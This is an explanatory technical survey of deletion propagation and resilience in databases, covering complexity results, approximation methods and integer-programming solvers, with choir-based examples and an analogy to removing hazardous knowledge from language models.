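Even if every query in a union preserves its keys, several of them can produce the same answer, and Cong and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-hard.

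Key preservation is often stricter than necessary. A functional dependency is a rule that the value in one column determines the value in another. If each choir member can belong to only one group, the person determines the group, so Ana has at most one witness for the budget and the choir has only two options to compare.

A dependency in the other direction, where the group determines the person, is even better. If each group has only one member, the choir can stop all of Ana's groups from opening the budget without affecting anyone else. A permission tuple contains only a group and a file, but the group determines the person, so the permissions table in effect contains both returned columns, person and file.

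*A Dichotomy in the Complexity of Deletion Propagation with Functional Dependencies* (Kimelfeld, 2012) extends head domination to account for such rules. Every query without self-joins is still either easy or hard, but the rules move some queries from hard to easy. The easy cases may include much ordinary database work, since Buneman and colleagues remark that most joins use foreign keys (columns that refer to another table's key) and that joins based on keys make it easy to decide whether a lossless deletion exists.

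### Removing many answers at once

A query can be easy when one answer must be removed but hard when many must be. Suppose a choir group has twenty singers and twenty songs, and the view lists every singer with every song, without dropping any columns. The choir wants to remove some of the 400 pairs because the songs don't suit those singers' voices. It can do so only by removing singers or songs from the group.

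The choir has two options for one unsuitable pair. With 100 unsuitable pairs, it could make up to 2<sup>100</sup> combinations of choices, although many would lead to the same deletion. It needs to choose a set of singers and a set of songs with no unsuitable pair between them, so that as many pairs as possible remain. This is the maximum edge biclique problem, which is NP-hard.

Here, a quick method can keep the loss within twice the minimum. Integer programming, which Makhija and Gatterbauer use for deletion propagation, would assign each tuple a 0 to keep it or a 1 to delete it. The problem becomes easy if the numbers can be fractions. The two numbers for each unsuitable pair must add up to at least 1, and the loss for each other pair is the larger of its two numbers. After finding the fractions with the lowest total loss, the choir deletes every tuple whose number is at least one half.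 This removes every unsuitable pair, since two numbers that add up to at least 1 can't both be below one half. Each suitable pair it loses already added at least one half to the fractional loss, so the true loss is at most double the fractional one. If the query joined *k* tables instead of two, the same method would stay within *k* times the minimum.

In *Multituple deletion propagation*, Kimelfeld and colleagues sort all conjunctive queries without self-joins into three classes by how hard it is to limit the loss when there are many targets. The choir example includes a query from each class.

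| Finding a deletion with little loss | Example |
|---|---|
| Easy to find the best one | Access that requires a signed agreement: delete one agreement for each target |
| NP-hard to find the best one, but possible to get within a fixed multiple | Singers and songs, with no columns dropped |
| NP-hard to get within any multiple | Users, groups and files |

With many targets, some queries are in the middle class, meaning they are too hard to solve exactly but still allow a useful guarantee. This class is new, because with one target a query without self-joins is either easy or impossible to approximate in this sense. For queries in the middle class, it is also easy to tell whether a lossless deletion exists, because a solution within a fixed multiple of the smallest possible loss must lose nothing when that loss is zero. In the singers example, the choir only has to check whether every unsuitable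 pair includes a singer with no suitable songs or a song with no suitable singers.

Cong and colleagues had already shown that removing a group of answers is NP-hard even for queries that only join tables. The difficulty in their proof is finding the smallest deletion that loses no other answers, which their version of the problem requires. Avoiding losses is easy in this case because the target is the entire view, so deleting every row of one table would be enough. The proof translates the set-cover problem into a database with a row for each available set and an answer for each element. Deleting a row removes the answers for every element in its set, so the smallest deletion gives the smallest cover. Queries without joins remain easy even for groups, since every deletion is forced.

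The problem becomes even harder when the unwanted answers come from several queries. Cai, Miao and Li prove in *Deletion Propagation for Multiple Key Preserving Conjunctive Queries* that staying within any constant multiple of the minimum loss is NP-hard, even if none of the queries drops a column.

The proof uses a variant of set cover with red and blue elements, where the goal is to cover every blue element and as few red ones as possible. Blue elements stand for unwanted answers, red elements for answers to keep, and each set for a source tuple whose deletion removes several answers. An element in many sets becomes an answer that depends on many tuples, so the queries in the proof get longer as the problem grows. If no query joins more than *k* tables, the method with fractions still keeps the loss within *k* times the minimum. The negative result therefore requires answers that depend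 on many tuples at once.

Cai and colleagues also consider a balanced version of the problem, which allows some unwanted answers to remain and minimizes the total number of unwanted answers kept and good answers lost. This is closer to unlearning, where removal is usually partial. The same hardness result applies, so allowing partial removal doesn't make the problem easy in general.

### One fact or a whole domain

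Removing one dangerous fact from a language model is like removing one answer, and removing a whole field of dangerous knowledge is like removing many. If the analogy holds, the size of the field may matter less than whether its boundary follows the way the facts are stored. The choir can revoke all of Ana's access without affecting anyone else's by deleting her memberships, however many files she can open. Revoking a few scattered permissions from different people can do more damage, because the tuples behind them also support access that should stay.

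A large field could therefore be easier to remove than a small one, if its dangerous answers depend mostly on facts that nothing else uses. Dual-use knowledge looks more like the scattered permissions. The ConceptGuard benchmark, for example, classes some uses of a concept as harmful and others as benign. People can also ask a model about the same facts in many ways, which makes it more like a database with several queries than one with a single view.

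The analogy also suggests that developers should consider where to draw the boundary between answers to remove and answers to keep. If almost all of one singer's songs are unsuitable, the choir may do best to drop the singer and lose the few suitable ones. A developer might likewise sacrifice a few harmless answers whose supporting facts are almost entirely hazardous, or keep a few mildly hazardous answers because deleting them would remove too much else. Both choices depend on how much each answer is worth, which a count of lost answers doesn't measure.

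## When is the smallest set of deletions easy to find?

Counting only deleted tuples simplifies deletion propagation, because the other answers no longer matter. The task is to break every witness of the target with as few deletions as possible. This is easy for some queries and NP-hard for others.

### Hitting every witness

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one element from each set. Each of the target's witnesses is a set of tuples, and deleting tuples removes the target exactly when the deleted tuples form a hitting set for the witnesses. The smallest hitting set gives the lowest source side effect.

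Suppose the choir keeps copies of the budget in three cupboards, one each in the hall, the office and the attic. Ana belongs to four groups, which have these keys:

| Ana's group | Cupboards it can open |
|---|---|
| Singers | Hall |
| Librarians | Hall |
| Tour party | Hall |
| Committee | Hall, office, attic |

Each membership, key and copy is one tuple, so there are thirteen tuples. Ana has six routes to the budget, one for each key. Each route is a witness made up of a membership, a key and a copy.

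Taking Ana out of every group requires four deletions, and emptying every cupboard requires three. The smallest set of deletions has only two tuples, Ana's committee membership and the copy in the hall. One deletion can't be enough, because her route through the singers and the hall shares no tuple with her route through the committee and the office.

*Resilience for Regular Path Queries* (Amarilli, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2024) uses two rules to shrink hitting-set problems without changing the size of the best solution. The first drops any witness that contains all of another witness, because breaking the smaller one breaks both. The second drops a tuple from consideration if another tuple belongs to every witness that the first does, because deleting the other tuple breaks all the same witnesses. For example, the second rule drops the singers' key because it belongs to only one route,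 and deleting the copy in the hall breaks that route and three others. In this example, the rules leave only the best two tuples to delete. In harder cases, the rules stop applying while much of the problem is still unsolved.

### How close a quick method can get

Hitting set is equivalent to set cover, since each tuple "covers" the witnesses that contain it. The greedy method for set cover therefore also works here. It repeatedly deletes the tuple that breaks the most surviving witnesses. With a thousand witnesses, it deletes at most about 7.5 times as many tuples as necessary.

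Buneman and colleagues proved that no efficient method can do much better in general, by showing how to rewrite any hitting-set problem as a deletion problem. In the choir example, suppose a concert can go ahead with any one of several programmes, each of which needs certain singers. Each singer has a separate table with a single row, which means that the singer is available. Each programme has a query that joins the tables of the singers it needs, and a union combines these queries. The union returns an answer if at least one programme is possible. Removing that answer with the fewest deletions means finding the smallest group of singers whose absence rules out every programme.

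The proof for queries that join and project is similar. One table has a row for each set and a column for each of the *n* elements. Extra rows in the other tables ensure that breaking a set through an element it doesn't contain takes *n* deletions, as many as deleting every element.

A known limit on set cover applies to both versions. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a multiple that grows more slowly than the logarithm, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm that takes only slightly longer than polynomial time.

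However, the queries in these proofs get longer as the problem grows. If the query is fixed and joins *k* tables, a simple method deletes at most *k* times the minimum number of tuples. It picks any remaining witness, deletes all its tuples, and repeats until no witnesses remain. The witnesses it picks have no tuples in common, so even the smallest set of deletions must include at least one tuple from each. In the cupboard example, the method might pick the route through the singers and the hall, then the route through the committee and the office. It would then delete six tuples, three times the minimum.

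The view side effect allows no such guarantee, even for a two-table query, because unlike the source side effect it can be zero.

### Minimal and minimum deletions

A minimal deletion contains no unnecessary tuples, and it is always easy to find by pruning. The pruning algorithm deletes every tuple in the target's witnesses, then restores them one at a time. If restoring a tuple brings back the target, the algorithm deletes that tuple again. This takes one run of the query per tuple.

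The result can be much larger than the minimum, depending on the order. If the choir first restores the copy in the hall and then Ana's committee membership, it has to break all six routes separately and ends up with six deletions, none of which it can undo. If Ana belonged to a hundred groups whose keys opened only the hall cupboard, pruning in an unlucky order could leave a hundred deletions when removing the copy in the hall would be enough.

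Pruning is more useful after a method that already has a guarantee, because it never makes the deletion larger. If the choir prunes the six tuples from the two routes above, it ends up with the best two, whatever order it uses. For instance, it can't restore the copy in the hall while the librarians still have their key, or Ana's committee membership while the committee can still open the attic.

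### Tables in a line

Freire and colleagues study yes-or-no queries and define a query's resilience as the smallest number of tuples whose deletion changes its result from yes to no. High resilience means the result would hold despite many errors in the data.

Any target answer can become a yes-or-no question. For Ana and the budget, keep only Ana's memberships and the copies of the budget. The columns for the person and the document then have only one value each, so drop them. The query becomes

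Q() :- M(g), K(g,c), C(c)

where M lists Ana's groups, K lists which groups have keys to which cupboards, and C lists the cupboards that contain the budget. The resilience of this query is the source side effect of ending Ana's access.

A query is linear if there is a way to line up its tables so that each column appears in an unbroken run of them. Here g appears in M and K, and c appears in K and C, so the order M, K, C works. For a linear query without self-joins, the smallest deletion is a minimum cut in a network:

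1. Draw a start point and an end point. Between them, draw a point for each group and then a point for each cupboard.
2. Draw each tuple as a link. Memberships run from the start to the groups, keys run from the groups to the cupboards, and copies run from the cupboards to the end.
3. Find the fewest links whose removal leaves no path from the start to the end.

The paths through the network are exactly the witnesses. Each tuple is exactly one link, so cutting a link counts as deleting one tuple.

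Efficient methods for finding a minimum cut treat the links as pipes. If each pipe can carry one unit, the largest flow from start to end equals the number of links in the smallest cut. An algorithm can build the flow one path at a time, rerouting earlier paths where necessary, until it can add no more. In the example, one unit can flow through the singers and the hall, and another through the committee and the office. No third unit fits, so the smallest cut has two links.

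Pipes can also have different capacities, so the choir could give valuable tuples a higher capacity and look for the cut with the lowest total value. Wang and colleagues face a problem of this kind when they search for the lowest-weight set of supporting facts in a language model.

Buneman and colleagues had already used minimum cuts in 2002 for joins in which only neighbouring tables share columns. Linear queries also allow a column to appear in three or more consecutive tables.

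### Triangles and triads

The rehearsal query, which links singers to pianists (R), pianists to rooms (S) and rooms back to singers (T), is not linear:

Q() :- R(x,y), S(y,z), T(z,x)

In the order R, S, T, the singer column appears at both ends but not in the middle, and the other orders have the same problem with another column. A network would lead from a singer to a pianist, then to a room, and then to a singer, but the two singers could be different people. Paths with two different singers don't correspond to any possible rehearsal, and a cut could waste deletions on them.

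Freire and colleagues proved that this query is hard by translating 3SAT, which is like monotone 3SAT except that a single clause can ask for some variables to be true and others to be false. For a puzzle with *m* clauses, the translation works like this:

1. For each variable, build a ring of 12*m* tuples in which every two neighbours belong to one rehearsal. The third tuple in each of these rehearsals belongs to no other.
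2. The cheapest way to rule out all the rehearsals in a ring is to delete every other tuple, which takes 6*m* deletions. There are two ways to do this, one for true and one for false.
3. For each clause, add a rehearsal that uses one tuple from each of its three variables' rings. If the clause is true, at least one of these tuples is already gone.

If the puzzle has a solution, the choir can rule out every rehearsal with 6*mn* deletions, where *n* is the number of variables. If it has no solution, at least one clause's rehearsal always survives that many deletions, so the choir needs more.

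Adding a fourth table makes the problem easy. Suppose a rehearsal also requires the singer to be on a list of paid-up members, A(x). Taking Ana off the list rules out at least as many rehearsals as deleting any one of her tuples from R or T, so the choir can ignore R and T when choosing deletions. That leaves two candidates for deletion in each rehearsal, the singer's entry in A and the pianist-room tuple. A network can therefore place members on one side and pianist-room tuples on the other, and the smallest set of deletions is again a minimum cut.

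In Freire and colleagues' terms, A dominates R and T. One table dominates another if the choir can delete from both and the second has all of the first's columns and at least one more.

Domination doesn't always make the smallest set of deletions easy to find. Suppose the choir has lists of available singers, pianists and rooms, and a table W(x,y,z) of planned rehearsals. Each list dominates W, so the choir needs to delete only from the lists. But it can cancel each rehearsal by removing the singer, the pianist or the room, and finding the fewest removals that cancel every rehearsal is NP-hard. If rehearsals needed only a singer and a pianist, the two lists would form the two sides of a network, and the choir could find the fewest removals by computing a minimum cut.

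The hard queries share a structure that Freire and colleagues call a triad, which is a set of three tables whose rows can be deleted. Any two of the tables must connect through shared columns, possibly by way of other tables, without using a column of the third. In the rehearsal query, for example, R and S share the pianist column, which T doesn't have.

This result covers every conjunctive query without self-joins. If the query has a triad after all dominated tables are treated as closed to deletion, finding the smallest set of deletions is NP-hard. Otherwise, it takes polynomial time. A program can quickly check for triads without reading the data.

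Without triads, the tables can be arranged in a line. Among any three tables open to deletion, exactly one separates the other two, so it goes between them. Adding the remaining tables one at a time gives a complete order. The tables closed to deletion can then be given extra columns to fit into the line, because deletions from them don't need to be counted.

A triad needs three tables, so the smallest set of deletions is easy to find for every query that joins only two different tables. Head domination, which determines whether the view side effect is easy to minimize, can fail even with two tables.

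Rules about the data can remove a triad, and they never make the problem harder. For example, if each singer always works with the same pianist, removing a pianist does at least as much as removing one of that pianist's singers, so the choir can ignore the list of singers and choose only from the lists of pianists and rooms.

Protecting facts from deletion can make the problem easier or harder. If the choir may not delete from T, the rehearsal query has only two tables open to deletion and becomes easy. But if the choir may not remove anyone from the list of paid-up members, that list no longer dominates R and T, so the problem becomes hard again.

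Giving tuples different weights can have the same effect. If losing a member is far worse than losing any other tuple, the best deletion will leave the membership list alone, and the choir problem reverts to its hard version. Bodirsky, Semanišinová and Lutz (2023), in *The Complexity of Resilience Problems via Valued Constraint Satisfaction*, credit Makhija and Gatterbauer with finding a query that is easy when every tuple has the same weight but NP-hard when the weights can differ.

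### Which facts are most responsible

The smallest deletion also shows which facts contribute most to an answer. *Causes for Query Answers from Databases* defines a tuple as an actual cause of an answer if deleting it removes the answer, either on its own or after other deletions that leave the answer in place. The tuple's responsibility is 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the smallest number of other deletions required.

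Ana's committee membership has a responsibility of 1/2, because the choir needs to delete only the copy in the hall first. The singers' key has a responsibility of 1/4, because the choir must take Ana out of the other three groups before her access depends on that key alone.

A tuple is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to some minimal deletion, and it has the highest possible responsibility exactly when it belongs to a minimum deletion. *Query-Answer Causality in Databases* uses this link to transfer results between the problems of finding causes and finding deletions. Deciding whether a tuple is a cause is easy for conjunctive queries but NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) for some queries in Datalog, a language whose rules can refer to themselves, such as "a parent of an ancestor is also an ancestor."

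Measuring responsibility can be harder than finding the smallest deletion. For the rehearsal query with the list of paid-up members, the smallest deletion is easy to find, but Freire and colleagues proved that measuring responsibility is NP-hard. Measuring the responsibility of a pianist-room tuple requires keeping at least one rehearsal that uses it. Taking a singer off the list might cancel that rehearsal, so removing the singer is no longer always a good substitute for deleting one of the singer's other tuples. An earlier classification did not account for this and listed some hard queries as easy.

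### Using the same table twice

Freire and colleagues' classification doesn't cover queries with self-joins, such as the grandparent query, which uses one table of parents and children twice. A yes-or-no version of this query would check whether a family database records any grandparent.

The smallest deletion would be a minimum cut with two different tables in the same arrangement, but it is NP-hard to find with one table. Amarilli and colleagues prove the hardness result by starting from the vertex-cover problem of choosing the fewest points in a graph so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. They build a family tree in which each parent fact represents a point and each pair of facts that gives a grandparent represents a line.

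Finding the smallest set of deletions is hard when every grandparent relationship must be removed at once. Removing only the fact that Maria is Leo's grandparent is easy, because the database owner deletes one fact for each person who links them. Removing a single answer to the users, groups and files query is easy too.

Nobody has completely classified which queries with self-joins are easy and which are hard. Bodirsky and colleagues study the problem using valued constraint satisfaction, a general framework for choosing values that minimize a total penalty. In their version, a tuple can occur several times, and deleting it counts as one deletion per copy. They conjecture that their two tests, one for easy queries and one for hard ones, together cover every case.

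In *The Complexity of Resilience for Digraph Queries* (2026), Bodirsky and Semanišinová prove that every query they consider over a single two-column table, again with costs, is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. They also prove that, under a technical condition, replacing several different tables with the same table never makes the problem easier. A query that is hard because of a triad therefore stays hard after such a replacement.

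### Chains of facts

A regular path query checks whether a graph database contains a chain of links whose labels match a given pattern. The database stores facts as labelled links between points, such as a "husband" link from Camila to Xavier. Because the chain can be any length, the query models step-by-step deduction more closely than a join of a fixed number of tables does. Amarilli and colleagues (PODS 2025) study how hard it is to find the smallest set of deletions that breaks every matching chain.

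The simplest case is a chain that starts with an *a* link, continues through any number of *x* links and ends with a *b* link. The *a* links mark the starting points, the *b* links mark the end points and the *x* links form the network between them, so this is the minimum-cut problem.

The same method works for every local pattern. A pattern is local if it depends only on which labels can start a chain, which can end it and which can follow each other. In such a pattern, what can follow an *x* link doesn't depend on what came before it, so each fact needs only one link in the network.

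Now suppose that the chains *axb* and *cxd* match the pattern, but *axd* doesn't. If each *x* fact appears once in the network, the network also contains the false chain *axd*. If each *x* fact appears twice, once for each matching chain, deleting one fact takes two cuts. Amarilli and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of deletions is NP-hard for every pattern with this kind of conflict. These patterns include some that require counting, such as an *a* link followed by an even number of *x* links and then a *b* link.

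They also proved that the problem is NP-hard for a finite list of patterns if, after dropping every pattern that contains a shorter one from the list, any remaining pattern repeats a label. Limiting chain length can therefore make the problem harder. Breaking all chains with any number of *x* links between *a* and *b* is easy, but breaking only those with at most two *x* links is NP-hard. A minimum cut might waste deletions on longer chains that don't need to be broken. By analogy, if a language model could follow only short chains of facts, finding the fewest facts to remove could be harder than if it could follow chains of any length.

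The table gives examples from the paper, with each letter standing for one link.

| Chains to break | Finding the smallest deletion |
|---|---|
| *a*, any number of *x*, then *b* | Minimum cut |
| *ab*, *ad* or *cd* | Minimum cut |
| *ab* or *bc* | Minimum cut after reversing some chains |
| *abc* or *be* | Minimum cut after changing the network and its costs |
| *aa* | NP-hard |
| *axb* or *cxd* | NP-hard |
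| *ab*, *bc* or *ca* | NP-hard |
| *abcd*, *be* or *ef* | NP-hard |
| *ba*, or *a*, any number of *b*, then *c* | Unclassified |

The patterns *ab* and *bc* are not local, but reading *bc* backwards solves the problem because every chain in the network then ends with a *b* link. This no longer works if *ca* is added, because each of the three labels then pairs with the other two, and they can't be divided into labels that always come first and labels that always come last. Amarilli and colleagues conjecture that all patterns with this kind of obstacle are hard.

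Their extended version classifies two patterns that the conference paper left open, and both are easy. Every easy case they know of reduces to a minimum cut or a similar flow problem, but they haven't proved that all easy cases do.

Bodirsky and colleagues proved that, when facts in a graph can have different deletion weights, finding the set of deletions with the lowest total weight is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete for every regular path query. Their result also covers queries that follow links backwards, such as one that finds siblings by going from a child up to a parent and down to another child. A computer can test which case applies to any given query, but the test may take exponential time and doesn't provide a simple description of the easy queries. No equivalent result exists for graphs in which every fact has the same weight.

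All these results are about breaking every matching chain in the graph. Removing one conclusion, such as that Maria is Leo's grandparent, only requires breaking the matching chains between those two people. Amarilli and colleagues leave open how hard this version is. They expect the pattern *aa* to become easy but think longer patterns may remain hard.

Some deductions also combine several facts that don't form a single chain. For example, concluding that a choir member can vote may require knowing both that they paid a subscription and that they attended three rehearsals. Datalog can express such rules and apply them repeatedly, but finding the smallest deletion for Datalog queries in general is still an open problem, which Amarilli and colleagues expect to require new techniques.

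## How much does worst-case hardness matter in practice?

Even when a query is NP-hard, a method that always finds the best deletion but is sometimes very slow is useful if difficult databases are rare. Makhija and Gatterbauer developed such a method, which handles both ways of counting damage and several related problems that theorists had studied separately.

### Four kinds of requirement

In generalized deletion propagation, the user can name any number of views and attach one of four requirements to each:

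- **Delete:** at least a chosen number of answers must disappear.
- **Preserve:** at least a chosen number of answers must survive.
- **Minimize:** as few answers as possible should disappear.
- **Maximize:** as many answers as possible should disappear.

The delete and preserve requirements are strict. Among the deletions that satisfy them, the best one has the lowest value of

(answers lost from the minimize views) − (answers lost from the maximize views).

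Maximizing losses makes sense when the user wants to keep certain answers with as little data as possible. Luo, Makhija and Gatterbauer (2026), in *GDPView*, give the example of ten truck routes that link suppliers to two distributors through manufacturers and warehouses. The company can ask four different questions about the same network:

| What must be true afterwards | Goal | Routes removed |
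|---|---|---|
| No distributor receives goods | Remove as few routes as possible | 2 |
| At least half the distributors receive nothing | Remove as few routes as possible | 1 |
| Every distributor still receives goods | Remove as many routes as possible | 6 |
| At least half the distributors still receive goods | Remove as many routes as possible | 7 |

### The integer program

Makhija and Gatterbauer translate these requirements into an integer program, which is a set of linear inequalities over whole-number variables and a sum to minimize. Each source tuple *t*, witness *w*, and answer *v* has a variable (X[*t*], X[*w*], or X[*v*]) that is 1 if the item is deleted and 0 if it is not. If five answers must leave a view, the variables for that view's answers must add up to at least 5.

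Four propagation constraints connect the tuples to the answers:

| Constraint | Meaning | Views that need it |
|---|---|---|
| X[*t*] ≤ X[*w*] for each tuple *t* in *w* | Deleting a tuple breaks every witness that contains it | Preserve, minimize |
| X[*w*] ≤ the sum of X[*t*] over the tuples in *w* | A witness breaks only if at least one of its tuples goes | Delete, maximize |
| 1 + the sum of (X[*w*] − 1) over the witnesses of *v* ≤ X[*v*] | An answer disappears if all its witnesses break | Preserve, minimize |
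| X[*v*] ≤ X[*w*] for each witness *w* of *v* | An answer disappears only if all its witnesses break | Delete, maximize |

Each view needs only two of the constraints, because only one kind of error matters for each. The program must never count an answer as gone from a delete view while one of its witnesses survives, or as present in a minimize view after its last witness has broken.

The earlier example with four possible deletions makes a small test. Its tables are R = {(a,x1), (a,x2), (b,x1)} and S = {(x1,c), (x2,c), (x2,d)}, and the target is (a,c). The two witnesses of the target must break, so

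- X[(a,x1)] + X[(x1,c)] ≥ 1
- X[(a,x2)] + X[(x2,c)] ≥ 1

The other two answers have one witness each, so each disappears if either of its tuples does:

- X[(a,d)] ≥ X[(a,x2)] and X[(a,d)] ≥ X[(x2,d)]
- X[(b,c)] ≥ X[(b,x1)] and X[(b,c)] ≥ X[(x1,c)]

The program minimizes X[(a,d)] + X[(b,c)]. Setting X[(a,x1)] and X[(x2,c)] to 1 and everything else to 0 satisfies every inequality and gives a total of 0, so deleting these two tuples loses no other answers. To minimize the number of deleted tuples instead, the user would keep the first two inequalities and minimize the sum of the six tuple variables.

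### Why easy cases need no special treatment

Solving integer programs is also NP-hard, so this translation doesn't remove the difficulty, but it lets the user run commercial solvers, which companies have spent decades improving.

A solver starts with the linear relaxation, an easier version of the program that allows fractions. Its lowest total is never above the true minimum, because it also allows every whole-number solution. If the solver finds a whole-number solution with the same total, that solution is optimal and the solver can stop. Otherwise, it picks a variable with a fractional value and solves the program once with that variable set to 0 and once with it set to 1. It keeps splitting and drops any branch that can't beat the best solution so far. In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially.

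Suppose the choir has planned three rehearsals and wants to cancel them all by removing as few singers, pianists or rooms as possible:

- Ana with Pat in the hall
- Ana with Quinn in the office
- Ben with Pat in the office

No single removal cancels all three rehearsals, so the true minimum is two. But Ana, Pat and the office each appear in two rehearsals. If fractional removals are allowed, removing half of each gives every rehearsal two halves, which count as one full removal, for a total of only 1.5. The solver has to branch to close the gap between 1.5 and 2.

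Queries with no triad and no self-joins never have this kind of gap. Their smallest deletion is a minimum cut, and allowing fractions doesn't make the cut smaller, so the relaxation gives the true minimum on every database. Makhija and Gatterbauer take this result from their earlier *A Unified Approach for Resilience and Causal Responsibility with Integer Linear Programming*, since the two programs are identical when the goal is to delete the fewest tuples. Nobody has to check for triads or build the network, because the solver detects that the relaxation is good enough.

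Other problems need a better set of inequalities. Suppose Ana belongs to two groups and is on the list of paid-up members. A view lists everyone who is paid up and in at least one group, and the choir wants to delete as many tuples as possible while keeping Ana in the view. It can delete only one tuple, which must be one of her group memberships. The relaxation can half-delete all three tuples, for a total of 1.5. Each of Ana's two witnesses is then half broken, and together they satisfy the third constraint just as one intact witness would.

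Makhija and Gatterbauer close this gap with a smoothing constraint. An answer needs only one surviving witness, so the program can mark exactly one as preserved and ignore the rest. For each preserved answer *v* and tuple *t*, they require

X[*t*] ≤ 1 + the sum of (X[*w*] − 1) over the witnesses of *v* that contain *t*.

Ana's entry on the paid-up list is in both witnesses. If each witness is half broken, the right-hand side is 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, so the program can't delete any part of the entry. The relaxation's best total falls to the correct value, 1. The new constraint rules out misleading fractions without changing any true optimum.

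Makhija and Gatterbauer also state that the relaxation is exact for the view side effect whenever a query has head domination. Their proof assumes that such queries always allow a lossless deletion, but some don't. Suppose a view lists every combination of two singers, two pianists and two rooms. Removing one of the eight combinations requires deleting its singer, pianist or room, and each choice loses three other combinations. The relaxation can instead delete a third of all three, which loses a third of each of six other combinations, so it gives a total of two when the true minimum is three. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold as stated, though the solver can still settle this case quickly because it has only three tuples to try.

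The relaxation can also be useless for hard queries. In the choir example built from a logic puzzle, the relaxation can remove the target by half-deleting both tuples that link Ana to the budget through each group. Every other answer at risk has three half-broken witnesses, so the program counts no loss. The relaxation therefore gives zero whether or not the puzzle has a solution, and the solver has to branch to determine whether one exists.

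A hard query may still be easy to solve on particular data. Makhija (2025), in *Reverse Query Optimization*, proves that the relaxation gives the exact smallest deletion whenever a formula for the witnesses can mention each tuple just once, as it can for the choir's original tables. The relaxation is also exact when functional dependencies in the data turn a hard query into an easy one, even if the solver isn't given those dependencies.

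Makhija tested this on TPC-H, a standard benchmark database of customers, orders and suppliers. One query joined five tables in a ring. Measuring a tuple's responsibility for the answer to such a query is NP-hard in general. The joins used keys, but the solver received no information about the keys. Across 18 databases of increasing size, the solver's running time showed no sign of exponential growth.

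### What the experiments found

Makhija and Gatterbauer tested the general program with Gurobi, a commercial solver, mostly on randomly generated tables. In the first version of their paper, *A Unified and Practical Approach for Generalized Deletion Propagation* (2024), the largest runs had between one million and ten million witnesses. Running time depended mainly on the number of witnesses, regardless of the number of tuples or joined tables.

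They first compared the program with specialized algorithms on a query that is easy for three versions of the problem:

| Problem | General program compared with the specialized algorithm |
|---|---|
| Minimize the view side effect | About 20 times slower |
| Keep all answers with the fewest tuples | About 100 times faster |
| Remove any *k* answers with the fewest deletions | About 1,000 times faster |

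The program was slower on the view side effect because a trivial algorithm is enough for that query. The two large speed-ups may partly reflect how the algorithms it was compared with were programmed, since Makhija and Gatterbauer found no public code for them and implemented them from the published descriptions.

The choice of inequalities made a large difference. When the task was to keep all answers with the fewest tuples, the naive program took over three hours on one database, while the improved program took under 20 seconds. The naive relaxation was also off by more than 30% in some cases, while the improved one was always exact. A developer who tried only the naive program might have concluded that the problem was too hard, although the query is one of the easy ones.

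The first version of the paper also includes an NP-hard case. The query uses the same parent table twice, in effect to list the families in which someone is a grandparent. Removing one family from the list without affecting the others is simple, because the database owner can delete everything about that family. Removing a given number of families with the fewest deletions is NP-hard, and here the relaxation was not exact. But on random data, the solver took only slightly longer to find the true optimum than to solve the relaxation.

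The most realistic test applied the cost-cutting airline problem to more than 500,000 real flights by 17 airlines in January 2019, and also required each airline to keep its popular connections. Most cases took well under a minute to solve, with very roughly 10,000 to 100,000 witnesses each. Makhija and Gatterbauer had no cost data, so they assigned the costs at random.

These results suggest that NP-hardness alone is a poor reason to give up on finding the best deletion. They are weaker evidence about databases with many overlapping witnesses, since random tables seldom contain the structure that hardness proofs rely on. Makhija reports that solving time grows exponentially for hard queries in general. If a run takes too long, the solver can still return the best solution it has found, with a bound on how far that solution is from the optimum.

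### When any answers will do

In aggregated deletion propagation, at least *k* answers must disappear, but it doesn't matter which. *Aggregated Deletion Propagation for Counting Conjunctive Query Answers* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a university that wants to cut a certain number of entries from its course waiting lists. It can steer students away from a major, drop a course from the major's requirements or add seats to a course. The best plan reaches the target with the fewest changes.

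Being free to choose the answers can make the problem harder. Suppose the choir lists everyone who belongs to at least one active group:

Q(x) :- M(x,g), G(g)

M lists the members of each group, and G lists the active groups. The choir can easily remove Ana by deleting her memberships. If it has to remove fifty people, no matter which, closing whole groups is better, but a person leaves the list only when all their groups have closed. The choir therefore needs to find a few groups that together contain all the memberships of at least fifty people. Hu and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard.

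They also classified every query without self-joins as easy or hard. Some queries are easy because their data split into independent parts. Suppose a festival database covers several choirs, and every table and every answer includes the choir's name. Let *c*(*i*,*m*) be the fewest deletions that remove at least *m* answers from choir *i*, and let OPT(*i*,*s*) be the fewest that remove at least *s* answers from the first *i* choirs. Then

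OPT(*i*,*s*) = the minimum, over *m* from 0 to *s*, of OPT(*i* − 1, *s* − *m*) + *c*(*i*,*m*).

If each choir's own problem is easy, filling in a table of these values solves the whole problem in polynomial time. For hard queries that drop no columns, Hu and colleagues show that a greedy method stays within a factor of the minimum, and that factor grows with the logarithm of *k*. When a query also drops columns, even much weaker guarantees are unlikely.

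The integer program handles aggregated deletion by requiring the answers' variables to add up to at least *k*. Makhija and Gatterbauer's claim that its relaxation is exact for all the easy queries is also too strong. If a singer has ten songs and any five singer-song pairs must go, the relaxation allows half-deleting the singer, which gives a minimum of 0.5 deletions, while the true minimum is one. In this example the solver can round the relaxation's result up, because the number of deletions must be whole.

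Requiring a lower score on a test of hazardous questions is similar. If a developer wanted a model to fail any 50 more questions, the least damaging solution would remove the 50 answers easiest to separate from everything else. The hazardous answers most closely tied to harmless knowledge would tend to remain. A developer who considers some answers especially dangerous should therefore name them individually.

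### An illustration with forget, retain and adjacent views

The following example illustrates what removing hazardous knowledge could look like if a model's knowledge were a database. It is not an established method for language models.

| View | Contents | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | Hazardous answers | Delete all |
| Retain | Answers the developer can't afford to lose | Preserve all, or a chosen share |
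| Adjacent | Other harmless answers close in subject | Minimize losses |

The developer could also add the stored facts to the minimize views, to discourage unnecessary deletions. The maximize views can stay empty.

Take the invented family of Camila, Xavier and Wyatt again, and suppose that Xavier's mother is called Rosa. The forget view contains one answer, that Wyatt is Camila's child. As before, this fact must go, along with either the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father or the fact that he is Camila's husband:

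- X[child] ≥ 1
- X[father] + X[husband] ≥ 1

The adjacent view contains three answers: who Wyatt's father is, who Camila's husband is and who Camila's mother-in-law is. The program deletes the father fact because that loses only the first answer, while deleting the husband fact would lose the other two. If the adjacent view also included Wyatt's paternal grandmother, each choice would lose two answers.

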